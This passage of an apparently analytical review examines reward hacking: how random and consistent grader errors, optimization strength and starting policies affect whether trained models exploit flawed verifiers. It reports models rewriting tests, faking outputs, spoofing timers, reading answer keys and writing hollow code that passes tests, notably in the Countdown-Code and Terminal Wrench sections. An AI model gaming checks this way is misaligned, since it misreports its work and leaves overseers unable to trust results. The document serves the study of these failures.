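Suppose a developer is comparing concise and padded replies, and the concise ones are truly better by 0.05 points. One grader makes an independent mistake on every reply, typically 1 point in either direction. The average of *n* such scores is typically off by 1 ÷ √*n* points. With 10,000 scores for each style, each average is typically off by 0.01 points, so the concise style will almost certainly have the higher average.

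Another grader makes no random mistakes but adds 0.1 points to every padded reply. Its error on each one is a tenth as large as the first one's. But whether we average 10,000 scores or a million, the average is still off by 0.1, so padded replies lead by 0.05 points.

Training does this kind of averaging, because each update combines the scores of many outputs. Thinly spread errors are therefore worrying mainly when they point the same way. This also makes the skew gap in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues more informative than miscalibration, because random disagreements in opposite directions offset each other in the skew gap but all count toward miscalibration.

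### How much random error training tolerates

Researchers have tested the effect of random error mostly by training language models with verifiers and deliberately flipping some of the verifiers' marks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Random errors can also lower the final result when training stops after a fixed number of steps or when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

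A short calculation explains the tolerance. A common training method samples a group of outputs for each question and makes an output more likely if its reward is above the group's average. If the verifier flips every mark in the group, the signal A for each output becomes −A. When this happens with probability *p*, the average signal is

(1 − *p*)A − *p*A = (1 − 2*p*)A

as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive. At a flip rate of 20 percent, 60 percent of the signal remains. At 40 percent, a fifth remains, and at 50 percent nothing does.

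Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. They define

J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs accepted) − (share of correct outputs rejected)

In their simplified model of training, the policy eventually learns to answer correctly whenever J is above zero, and a smaller positive J only slows the learning. When J is zero, the policy doesn't improve, and when J is negative, it gets worse. A verifier that accepts 20 percent of wrong programs and rejects 20 percent of correct ones has a J of 0.6, the same factor as above.

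Experimental results are roughly consistent with this. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for randomly chosen mathematics questions, and Plesner and colleagues did something similar for short programming problems. The table shows the loss in performance compared with training on clean rewards.

| Task and model | What gets flipped | Flip rate | Loss in percentage points |
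|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen-2.5-7B (Lv and colleagues) | All outputs for a question | 40% | 3.8 |
| Programming, Qwen3 8B (Plesner and colleagues) | All outputs for a question | 20% | Under 1 |
| Same | All outputs for a question | 30% | 2.0 |
| Same | Single outputs | 10% | 3.6 |
| Same | Single test results | 10% | 4.6 |

The programming results dropped substantially at a flip rate of 40 percent, and the mathematics training collapsed at 50 percent. The programming estimates are uncertain, and the data are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points at a flip rate of 20 percent.

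Flipping marks one at a time did more damage than flipping whole groups, although Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite. Flipping a whole group preserves the information about which outputs differ, while separate flips scramble it. Plesner and colleagues had only two runs for each kind of separate flip, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The tolerance also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the mathematics experiment at a flip rate of 30 percent, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had probably seen a popular mathematics benchmark before training, which can make almost any reward look useful. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested it on newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards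 produced clear gains, while random or wrong rewards produced little or no improvement.

### Consistent errors in verifiers

Real verifiers seldom make errors at random. A checker that rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5" will reject it every time. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 percent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the checker had usually rejected these because of language, formatting or notation.

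Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared consistent errors with random ones. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, a task with an exact checker, and built specific faults into that checker. Random mistakes delayed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. Several kinds of consistent wrong rejection had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid being rejected. For example, when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

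Training went worse when the checker consistently accepted wrong answers. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps it was accepting nearly everything the model wrote, which left no differences to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. A second checker accepted half that range, allowing near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially one of the two, probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed their answers in the same direction.

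Another checker accepted any reply that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the share of correct answers leveled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the share fell to 0.6 percent because the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result.

Wrong answer keys are also consistent errors, so Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that random flips are a poor model of practice. They trained a model on mathematics problems whose answer keys contained mistakes typical of that model. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They also hand-checked 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries and found that 372 needed correcting.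 Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Consistent errors are not always harmful, however. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tests that wrongly accepted some bad programs. The flaw raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps. A consistent error does the most damage when the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it.

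### Many outputs, one direction

The main objection to treating diffuse error as the harder case is that one correction may remove it everywhere, as with a length bias.

Many reward models make the objection concrete. Such a model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, *h*, and its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If length bias corresponds to one direction in that list, an engineer can take the direction out of the weights and correct every score at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, do this with the formula

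new weights = *w* − λ (*w*·*C* ÷ *C*·*C*) *C*

where *w* is the old weights, *C* is the direction in which *h* tends to move as the feature increases, and λ sets how much of the correction to apply. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up.

Suppose *h* has only two entries, quality and length, with weights of 1 and 0.1. If *C* is (0, 1), pure length, the full correction gives weights of 1 and 0, as it should. But if longer replies in the data also tend to be better, *C* might be (0.3, 1). The full correction then gives weights of about 0.89 and −0.27, so the reward model penalizes length. Liu and colleagues limit this side effect by capping how much a correction may reduce accuracy on a separate set of comparisons.

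They tested the method on five reward models and three benchmarks in which style and quality often conflict. Combining several corrections raised average accuracy on the benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, which was more than either of two methods that retrained the reward model. The edited rewards also made chatbots less wordy and less sycophantic at similar quality. Still, removing a few directions left most of the errors in place on the first benchmark, where average accuracy rose from 52.5 to 60.8 percent and guessing would give 50.

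*One Bias After Another* lists style and sycophancy among the biases that don't reduce to one direction. Correcting one feature can also shift the problem to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. The replies got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither happened in training without the penalty. Length and confidence are correlated, so when length was no longer rewarded, the policy moved toward confidence.

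An engineer also has to know which direction to remove. Liu and colleagues start from a list of named features, such as length and confidence. Such a list is unlikely to include a preference for communion over agency, which researchers found only when they scored an entire vocabulary.

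## The view that optimization decides which errors matter

A third view holds that training changes how often an error occurs, whereas the first two treat an error's location as a fixed property of the grader. Training moves the policy toward whatever the proxy over-rewards, so an error that is rare before training can appear in most of the policy's outputs afterward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this "optimization amplification". Whether it happens depends on how strongly training optimizes, what the policy did at the start and what it can learn.

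### The policy that training aims for

Developers often train a language model to maximize its average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

objective = average proxy reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) over the outputs y that π produces. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a small β allows more optimization.

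This objective has an exact solution, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a constant λ (a Lagrange multiplier) enforces this. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + 1) + λ = 0

where r(y) is the proxy reward. Since β and λ are the same for every output, log π(y) − log π_ref(y) equals r(y) ÷ β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

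π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, multiply each output's original probability by exp(proxy reward ÷ β), then rescale.

Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior, which is updated using the reward. An output with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero.

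### A rare error that takes over

Suppose we train on each of the two graders from the 10,000-output example, with β equal to 1 and all outputs equally good, so that only the errors distinguish them. The one-flaw grader gives a single output 12 points too many, which multiplies that output's weight by e^12, or about 163,000. The other 9,999 outputs keep a weight of 1, so the overscored output gets 163,000 ÷ (163,000 + 9,999), or about 94 percent of the policy's probability.

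| Error | Share of outputs before training | Share after, β = 1 | Share after, β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, 12 points too high | 0.01% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| One output, 4 points too high | 0.01% | 0.5% | 94% |
| Half of the outputs, 0.5 points too high | 50% | 62% | 82% |

Before training, the half-point grader had about 200 times as much average error as the one-flaw grader. After training with β = 1, the one-flaw grader has about 36 times as much as the half-point grader, 11.3 points against 0.31. The one-flaw grader's error has also gone from concentrated to diffuse, by the definition used here. Its concentration was 100 percent under the reference policy and is about 1 percent under the trained policy, because nearly everything the trained policy produces is the same overrated output.

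At β = 1, an error of 4 points barely changes the policy, but an error of 9.2 points gives the flawed output half the probability, because its weight then equals that of all the other outputs together. In general, an output with a small initial probability *p* needs a lead of about β × ln(1/*p*) to reach half. Rarity gives limited protection, because making the output ten times rarer raises this threshold by only 2.3β points. At β = 1, a one-in-a-billion output needs a lead of 20.7 points.

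How much optimization favors a flawed output depends on its lead in proxy reward, which is the error minus the output's shortfall in true reward. If the output is truly 3 points worse than the rest, a 12-point error gives it a lead of 9. The policy then produces it about 45 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls by 1.3 points. If the output is truly 12 points worse, it has no lead and its probability stays at 0.01 percent, so a very large error on a terrible output can be harmless.

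By contrast, a thinly spread error that already affects half the outputs can at most double its share. The error from a length bias can keep growing as replies get longer, but only gradually. Suppose reply lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 400 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the grader adds 0.1 points per 100 words. The formula then raises the average length by 10 words at β = 1 and by 100 words at β = 0.1. Drawing many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one also favors overrated outputs, and how much depends on how often very large errors occur.

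### Errors that training leaves alone

The formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum, but real training usually stops earlier. Shang and colleagues study the path instead. They analyze *policy gradient*, the standard family of training methods, which includes the comparison with a group average described earlier. A policy holds an adjustable number for each output, its *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. In the simplest version of their model, a logit changes at the rate

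probability of the output × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

When either factor works against an output, an error on that output does little harm:

- **Low proxy reward.** If an output's proxy reward is below the average at the start, its own contribution pushes its probability down. The average never falls during training in this model, so the push stays negative. Whether the grader should have scored the output slightly higher or lower hardly matters, unless it is the best output.
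- **Low initial probability.** If the policy almost never produces an output, the first factor is close to zero. One might think that this matters only because training is unlikely to sample the output. Shang and colleagues prove that it holds even when every possible output enters every update.

Other errors speed up learning. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the rest have −1. When the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward first moves almost all the probability to the mediocre output. Training then stalls, because the best output has become so improbable that its logit hardly changes. A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 avoids this delay, which can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

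Training can stall in the same way when a grader mistakenly gives a middling score to a bad but common output, even though the best output still has the highest score. Shang and colleagues saw this when they trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

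The theory covers a single prompt and a simplified policy, so the researchers also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They compared ordinary accuracy, the share of comparisons a reward model ranks correctly, with a version that does not penalize mistakes among low-scoring outputs. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve the language model most, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to comparisons between improbable outputs did not help consistently.

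### Why a low average error is no guarantee

The result about improbable outputs seems to conflict with *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025). Its subtitle is "Low training error does not guarantee low regret", where *regret* is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how regret can be high even when training error is low. A reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons people made, yet optimization can concentrate on outputs that the model scores far too high, which may have been rare in the data or missing from it.

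The damage depends on *coverage*, which here means how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the policy that supplied the data, averaged over the new policy's outputs. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

average error under the new policy ≤ √(coverage × average squared error in the data)

The one-flaw grader has an average squared error of 0.0144 under the reference policy. A policy that always produces the flawed output makes it 10,000 times more likely, so the limit is √(10,000 × 0.0144), or 12 points, which equals that policy's actual error. The half-point grader has a larger average squared error, 0.125, but a policy spread evenly over the overrated half makes those outputs only twice as likely, so the limit is 0.5 points. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove limits on regret that depend on coverage.

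Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no imperfect proxy is safe against every change of policy when policies can act at random. In their example, a cleaning robot's proxy reward is 1 point for any clean room, while the true reward is 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the attic. This proxy ranks definite cleaning plans safely but can misrank random mixtures of them. A robot that cleans the kitchen half the time averages a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1. If it instead cleans the attic 60 percent of the time, its proxy reward rises to 0.6 and its true reward falls to 0.6.

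The two results are compatible because the guarantee from Shang and colleagues has a time limit. They fix a training time *T* and show how improbable the wrongly scored outputs must be at the start for the policy to stay close to one trained on the true reward. Take the largest error their scale allows, give each output's feature vector a length of 1, and let the two policies differ by at most 1 percent. The wrongly scored outputs must then start with a combined probability below

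0.01 ÷ exp(10*T*)

For *T* = 1 this is about one in 2 million, and for *T* = 2 about one in 50 billion. *T* is in the model's units, which don't convert directly into training steps. An error that is harmless in a short training run can therefore be ruinous in a long one.

Their equation for the logit also implies that such an error is hard to notice for most of that time. If one overrated output starts at a probability of 0.01 percent, and all the others are equally likely and equally rewarded, its probability at first grows at a rate proportional to its square. It stays below 1 percent for about 99 percent of the time it takes to reach 50 percent. An engineer who samples 100 outputs during that period will usually see nothing wrong.

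### One grader and two outcomes

The best evidence for this view would come from an experiment that holds the grader fixed and changes only the starting policy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. In its task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. The model writes two files, one with its answer and one with the test that checks the answer. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, while the true reward depends on whether the expression reaches the original target and uses each number once. A model can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

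The researchers trained eight models on this proxy directly. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the real task. They then collected about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every one that passed its test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer, so about 1.2 percent of these examples, fewer than 200, were cheats.

Models trained to imitate the examples still cheated at a rate near zero. But when reinforcement learning followed, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples first and then repeated the same reinforcement learning, with the same loophole in the proxy, that model's cheating stayed near zero throughout.

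The starting policy also affected which loophole a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, rewrote the test in essentially all of its cheats. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had learned to cheat without examples, changed the target every time it cheated.

Seeing a loophole did not always lead a model to exploit it. Llama-3.1-8B saw the same examples and almost never cheated, and two smaller models' cheating rates stayed below 20 percent. In another test with 2,000 examples, the researchers raised the share that showed cheating to 5, 10 or 20 percent. One small Llama model eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time in all three cases, and the share affected only how soon it reached that rate. A small Qwen model's cheating rate leveled off at about 19 percent with the lowest share and at around half with the two higher ones.

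### How rare is rare enough

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tests rarity more directly. In each 100-step training run, the company asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
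| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" and that rare hacks only take longer to learn. The table supports this down to about one story in 600. The starting rates all match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. The experiment also did not test a hack as rare as the one in the 10,000-output example. A run of 100 steps with 128 outputs each samples 12,800 outputs. If the policy did not change, a one-in-10,000 output would have a 28 percent chance of never appearing, and a one-in-a-million output would almost certainly not appear. Training cannot directly reinforce an output that is never sampled, although it may still make that output more likely by reinforcing similar ones.

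How often a model hacks at the start is also a poor guide to how soon hacking becomes common when other conditions vary. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems whose graders had known loopholes. The researchers recorded the step at which half of a model's outputs were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner when they sampled more attempts per problem, probably because rare hacks then turned up earlier. Presenting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. The researchers used a simulator to help choose four orders designed to delay hacking, and these nearly doubled the average time to reach that point compared with four standard orders.

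In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) kept the size of the error fixed and varied what triggered it. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a language model's grades whenever a reply had a chosen feature. On health questions, hacking began at step 68 when the feature was a phrase of blessing and at step 460 when it was self-praise. Hacking began sooner with features that tended to occur in good replies early in training, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good content. Two of the eight combinations of feature and task produced no hacking. The researchers suspect that those features were too rare in those tasks to be found in the time available.

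The difficulty of the real task also matters. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside nine visible writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did, half the replies contained "silver" by step 38. When the visible reward was the average over seven rules, which the model could improve gradually, reaching half took 77 steps. Banning the letter "v" made the hacking worse, even though "silver" contains a "v", because the visible task became harder.

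*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, similarly reports that a small model that could not write correct programs often copied the reference solution instead. Training that compares each output's reward with the group average often also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If only one output in a group of 16 earns a reward, that reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1 if half of them do. Training therefore strongly reinforces a hack when it is the only output that earns a reward.

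Optimization does not amplify every available exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce hacking with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to the next.

### Sudden changes as systems become more capable

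Optimization also depends on which policies a system can represent. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by varying the size of the policy network on nine faulty proxies for traffic, pandemic, glucose and video-game tasks. Larger networks usually got more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell with size for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those, including the on-ramp example, it dropped abruptly at some size.

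Two of the traffic proxies set a penalty too low. Underpenalizing hard acceleration did not reduce the true reward at any size tested, while underpenalizing lane changes led to an abrupt drop. An error that comes from a wrong weight is likely to be spread thin, but knowing this was not enough to predict whether it would do harm.

Checking the proxy against the true reward beforehand would not have given much warning either. Pan and colleagues measured their correlation over runs of each policy, once in the first 1 percent of training and once when its proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only in the on-ramp task with speed as the proxy.

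These experiments used small networks in simulators, so they cannot show how often today's language models make such jumps. A sudden change in behavior may also have a gradual cause. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies what models learn before hacking becomes visible, including the ability to judge whether an answer is correct and predict whether the proxy will accept it. If engineers can measure that ability during training, they may be able to detect the problem while the hacking rate is still close to zero.

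## What catalogs of reward hacking show and what they leave out

Several research teams have published collections of reward hacking cases. Most of these collections start from failures that somebody noticed, so the counts depend on what people notice as well as on what the rewards get wrong. Even if nine in ten recorded failures were loopholes, loopholes might not make up nine in ten of all errors.

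### How researchers gathered the cases

The best-known collection is a public list that Victoria Krakovna started in April 2018 with 30 examples from earlier lists. Other researchers added to it through an online form, and by April 2020 it held about 60, according to Krakovna and colleagues. Krakovna screened the submissions for clear hacks rather than merely suboptimal solutions. This rule excludes many thinly spread errors, such as one that makes a chatbot's replies 5 percent too long.

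*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 accounts, 16 of them new. The researchers behind it asked colleagues and social media followers for stories in which an AI system surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe." They included a sample story to show how surprising a submission should be, and also approached people who had told them such stories before. Some of the accounts are triumphs, such as a famous move in Go, and only 12 appear in the chapter on reward hacking.

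In six of those 12 cases, the score itself was flawed. In the other six, the score may have been reasonable, but the environment allowed something the designers had not anticipated. Which group a case belongs to can depend on how researchers fix it. In one experiment with the game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's own competent AI then took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary, so this counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had penalized the agents for leaving, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward. The grouping is therefore weak evidence of how many states had the wrong reward.

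The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts hacks by the part of the system they exploit:

- *Feature level:* surface traits that raise the score, such as padding, flattery or formatting.
- *Representation level:* shortcuts in the reasoning, such as a guessed answer with an invented derivation. A verifier that checks only the answer cannot tell this from real work.
- *Evaluator level:* manipulation of the grader, such as a reply that contains instructions to the model judging it.
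- *Environment level:* changes to the tests, logs or cameras that produce the score.

The survey calls feature-level hacks the most common and says that hacks escalate to the later levels as capability grows. But how common each level looks depends on the grader, since a reward model can reward style and a pass/fail test suite mostly ignores it. The escalation also has exceptions. The survey puts camera-angle tricks at the environment level, but a simulated robot claw learned one in 2017, long before today's language models.

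The levels also don't correspond to concentrated and diffuse error. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, describe an environment-level flaw in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors. Every task used the same timer, and a submitted program could appear infinitely fast by replacing it with one that always returned zero. Few ordinary programs would do this, but the flaw affected every task, and one repair to the shared timer could fix it in all of them.

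### What Terminal Wrench measured

A more systematic catalog starts from a set of graders without knowing which are faulty. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Terminal Wrench* with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. In each task, an agent types commands into a computer to do a job such as configuring a server or training a model, and a verifier written for that task checks the result.

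The researchers added an instruction to each task telling the agent to cheat by finding a shortcut that the verifier would accept in place of the real work. They ran over 40,000 trials, and a language model judge found at least one hack in 395 tasks. The researchers then attacked those tasks again with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and confirmed that 331 were hackable, about 18 percent of the original 1,860. The rate ranged from 12.9 to 24 percent across the five benchmarks.

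The published data set contains 6,289 attempts to cheat. Of these, 3,632 were successful hacks, 1,216 turned out to be legitimate solutions and 1,441 earned no reward. Bercovich and colleagues assigned each hack to one or more categories:

| Category | Hacks | Share of the 3,632 hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation: passes the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| Output spoofing: fabricates the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
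| Constraint loophole: meets the letter of the task but not its intent | 849 | 23% |
| Structural extraction: reads the verifier's code or the answer key | 529 | 15% |
| Binary hijacking: replaces system tools or standard libraries | 428 | 12% |
| Algorithmic simplification: uses a trivial method that happens to pass | 339 | 9% |
| Mutable-input tampering: alters shared data through a side channel | 322 | 9% |
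| Keyword gaming: adds dead code to satisfy a text search | 312 | 9% |
| Metric spoofing: manipulates timers, counters or scores | 236 | 6% |
| Security downgrading: weakens security while reporting compliance | 80 | 2% |
| Deceptive rationalization: presents the exploit as legitimate | 38 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the categories overlap. They are shares of attempts, not of flaws, so a task that all three models hacked repeatedly counts many times. The table therefore doesn't show that 62 percent of verifier flaws allow hollow code.

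The 18 percent figure is the share of tasks in which these models found an exploit when told to look for one. It does not measure how often they would cheat unasked, which requires experiments without that instruction. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42 percent of its attempts, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The figure also depends on the attacker. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cheat on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that a smaller model could solve. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at least once on 37 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol on 69 percent and Claude Opus 5 on 87 percent. When the models could read the verifier's code, those figures rose to 95, 98 and 100 percent. The verifiers were the same each time, so the weaker or less informed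 attackers had missed many existing flaws.

Even the count for the original attacks has changed. Zhong and colleagues, from largely the same team, reported 323 hackable tasks in June, or 16 percent of a total that counted some tasks twice. In October, Zeng and colleagues reported 409, or 22 percent of 1,860. All three papers list 3,632 hacks. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, the number of hackable tasks rose from 14 of 89 in April to 47 in October.

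These percentages don't measure how concentrated the errors are. If a verifier accepts a hack, it is wrong about at least one output, but an ordinary policy might produce that output one time in ten or one time in a billion.

### Ten cases and three questions

Individual cases have more detail, and three questions help relate them to the dispute: whether the behavior was rare before training, whether a local patch (a correction that leaves most scores unchanged) would remove it, and whether the proxy is sound elsewhere. If all three answers are yes, the error fits the first view. Most of the ten cases here come from *AI Finds A Way*.

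One of the clearest loopholes comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down. The agent earned the reward in an unprecedented 40 percent of games without ever leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, and then wait until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had not discovered this. The reward is correct whenever the player isn't hallucinating, so adding that condition should fix it.

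A similar loophole appeared in Minecraft. By clicking an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory quickly enough, a player can make the item appear without crafting it. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent first trained on a broad range of human play learned this "ghost-crafting" and failed to learn real crafting. An agent first trained only on the opening minutes of human games, when players craft basic tools, did not have this problem. This supports the third view as well as the first, because the flaw prevented learning with only one of the two starting policies.

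In another StarCraft II experiment, agents earned rewards for damaging enemy units and their shields. One race's shields regenerate, so agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. The reward made sense for units without such shields. The researchers patched the exploit.

Other cases look much more like errors spread thin across many states. In a 2021 NetHack competition, the game's score rewarded killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. The score rewards this too much compared with real progress, and because every ordinary player does some of it, there is no single bad state to patch.

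CycleGAN, an image-translation system, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Its training rewarded it for restoring photographs to match the originals, although a map cannot contain all the detail in a photograph. The system hid the missing detail in faint patterns in the map's pixels. The training objective is too strict for almost every photograph, so correcting it for a few would not help.

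Four more cases resist the division:

- **Pokémon flowers.** An agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward for seeing new screens. In the starting town, moving water, flowers and people kept producing slightly new ones, so it stayed there. These screens are common, not rare, because every agent that leaves the first building can see them. Yet the researcher fixed the problem by raising one threshold.
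- **A flipped Lego block.** Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that had to stack a red block on a blue one and earned rewards for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block over. Penalizing flips would remove that behavior, but the reward would still not require the two blocks to line up.
- **The claw and the camera.** The robot claw mentioned above was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from video. It moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added visual cues for depth, which dealt with this trick. But people could have misjudged depth in many other clips too.
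- **Wedding parties.** A team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard on a score for positive sentiment, and every story it continued turned into a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who was on the team, suggested that the sentiment model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If so, a ban on weddings would only promote the next happiest event. What looks like a loophole may come from a preference that runs through all the scores.

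The tenth case is hollow code, the largest category in Terminal Wrench. The table gives a rough answer to each question for all ten.

| Case | Rare before training? | Would a local patch remove it? | Is the proxy sound elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack: hallucinated Oracle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minecraft: ghost-crafting | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft II: regrowing shields | Probably | Yes | Mostly |
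| Pokémon: watching flowers | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Lego: flipped block | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Claw in front of the camera | Unclear | Partly | Doubtful |
| Wedding parties | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Hollow code | Depends on the task | Often not | Depends on the task |
| CycleGAN: hidden detail | Unclear | No | No |
| NetHack: staying on early levels | No | No | No |

Of the ten cases, three fit the first view on every question, two are closer to the second and five are mixed. These counts illustrate how varied the recorded cases are, but they are not an estimate, because another choice of ten would give different counts. The answers in the first column are guesses based on the descriptions, since the accounts do not measure how often the behavior occurred before training.

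### Why hollow code resists the division

A test suite accepts any program that behaves correctly on the limited set of inputs it tests. If a verifier tests a sorting program on three non-empty lists, it will accept a program that stores the three sorted lists and has no sorting method. It will also accept a program that does sort but fails on empty lists. Catalogs collect exploits like the first program. The second has an ordinary bug, but the verifier accepts both because its tests are incomplete.

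*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. With a *coverage gap*, the tests never run some of the code that a change affects. With a *semantic blind spot*, they run the code but accept behavior that is only superficially correct. Terminal Wrench has examples of semantic blind spots. In one task, an agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks from their health data. Its script ignored the data and based its reports on file names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". In another, a script had to copy a disk image, and the agent instead created a second name for the same file. This passed the verifier's check that the copy existed and matched the original byte for byte.

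Incomplete tests also accept a good deal of wrong code from systems that are trying to solve the problem. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined AI-written fixes for problems in real software projects, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For each fix that passed all the tests, an auditor program tried to write a new test that the fix would fail and the reference solution would pass. It succeeded for 26.8 percent of these fixes. Some of those may be acceptable, since they may differ from the reference only in cases that the original request left open. But if even half are wrong, that is about 13 percent of the passing fixes, which is not rare.

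*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found something similar when a language model wrote the tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated tests, but 50 of those (21.8 percent) failed the projects' own tests. With GPT-4o, 33 percent failed. Both models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

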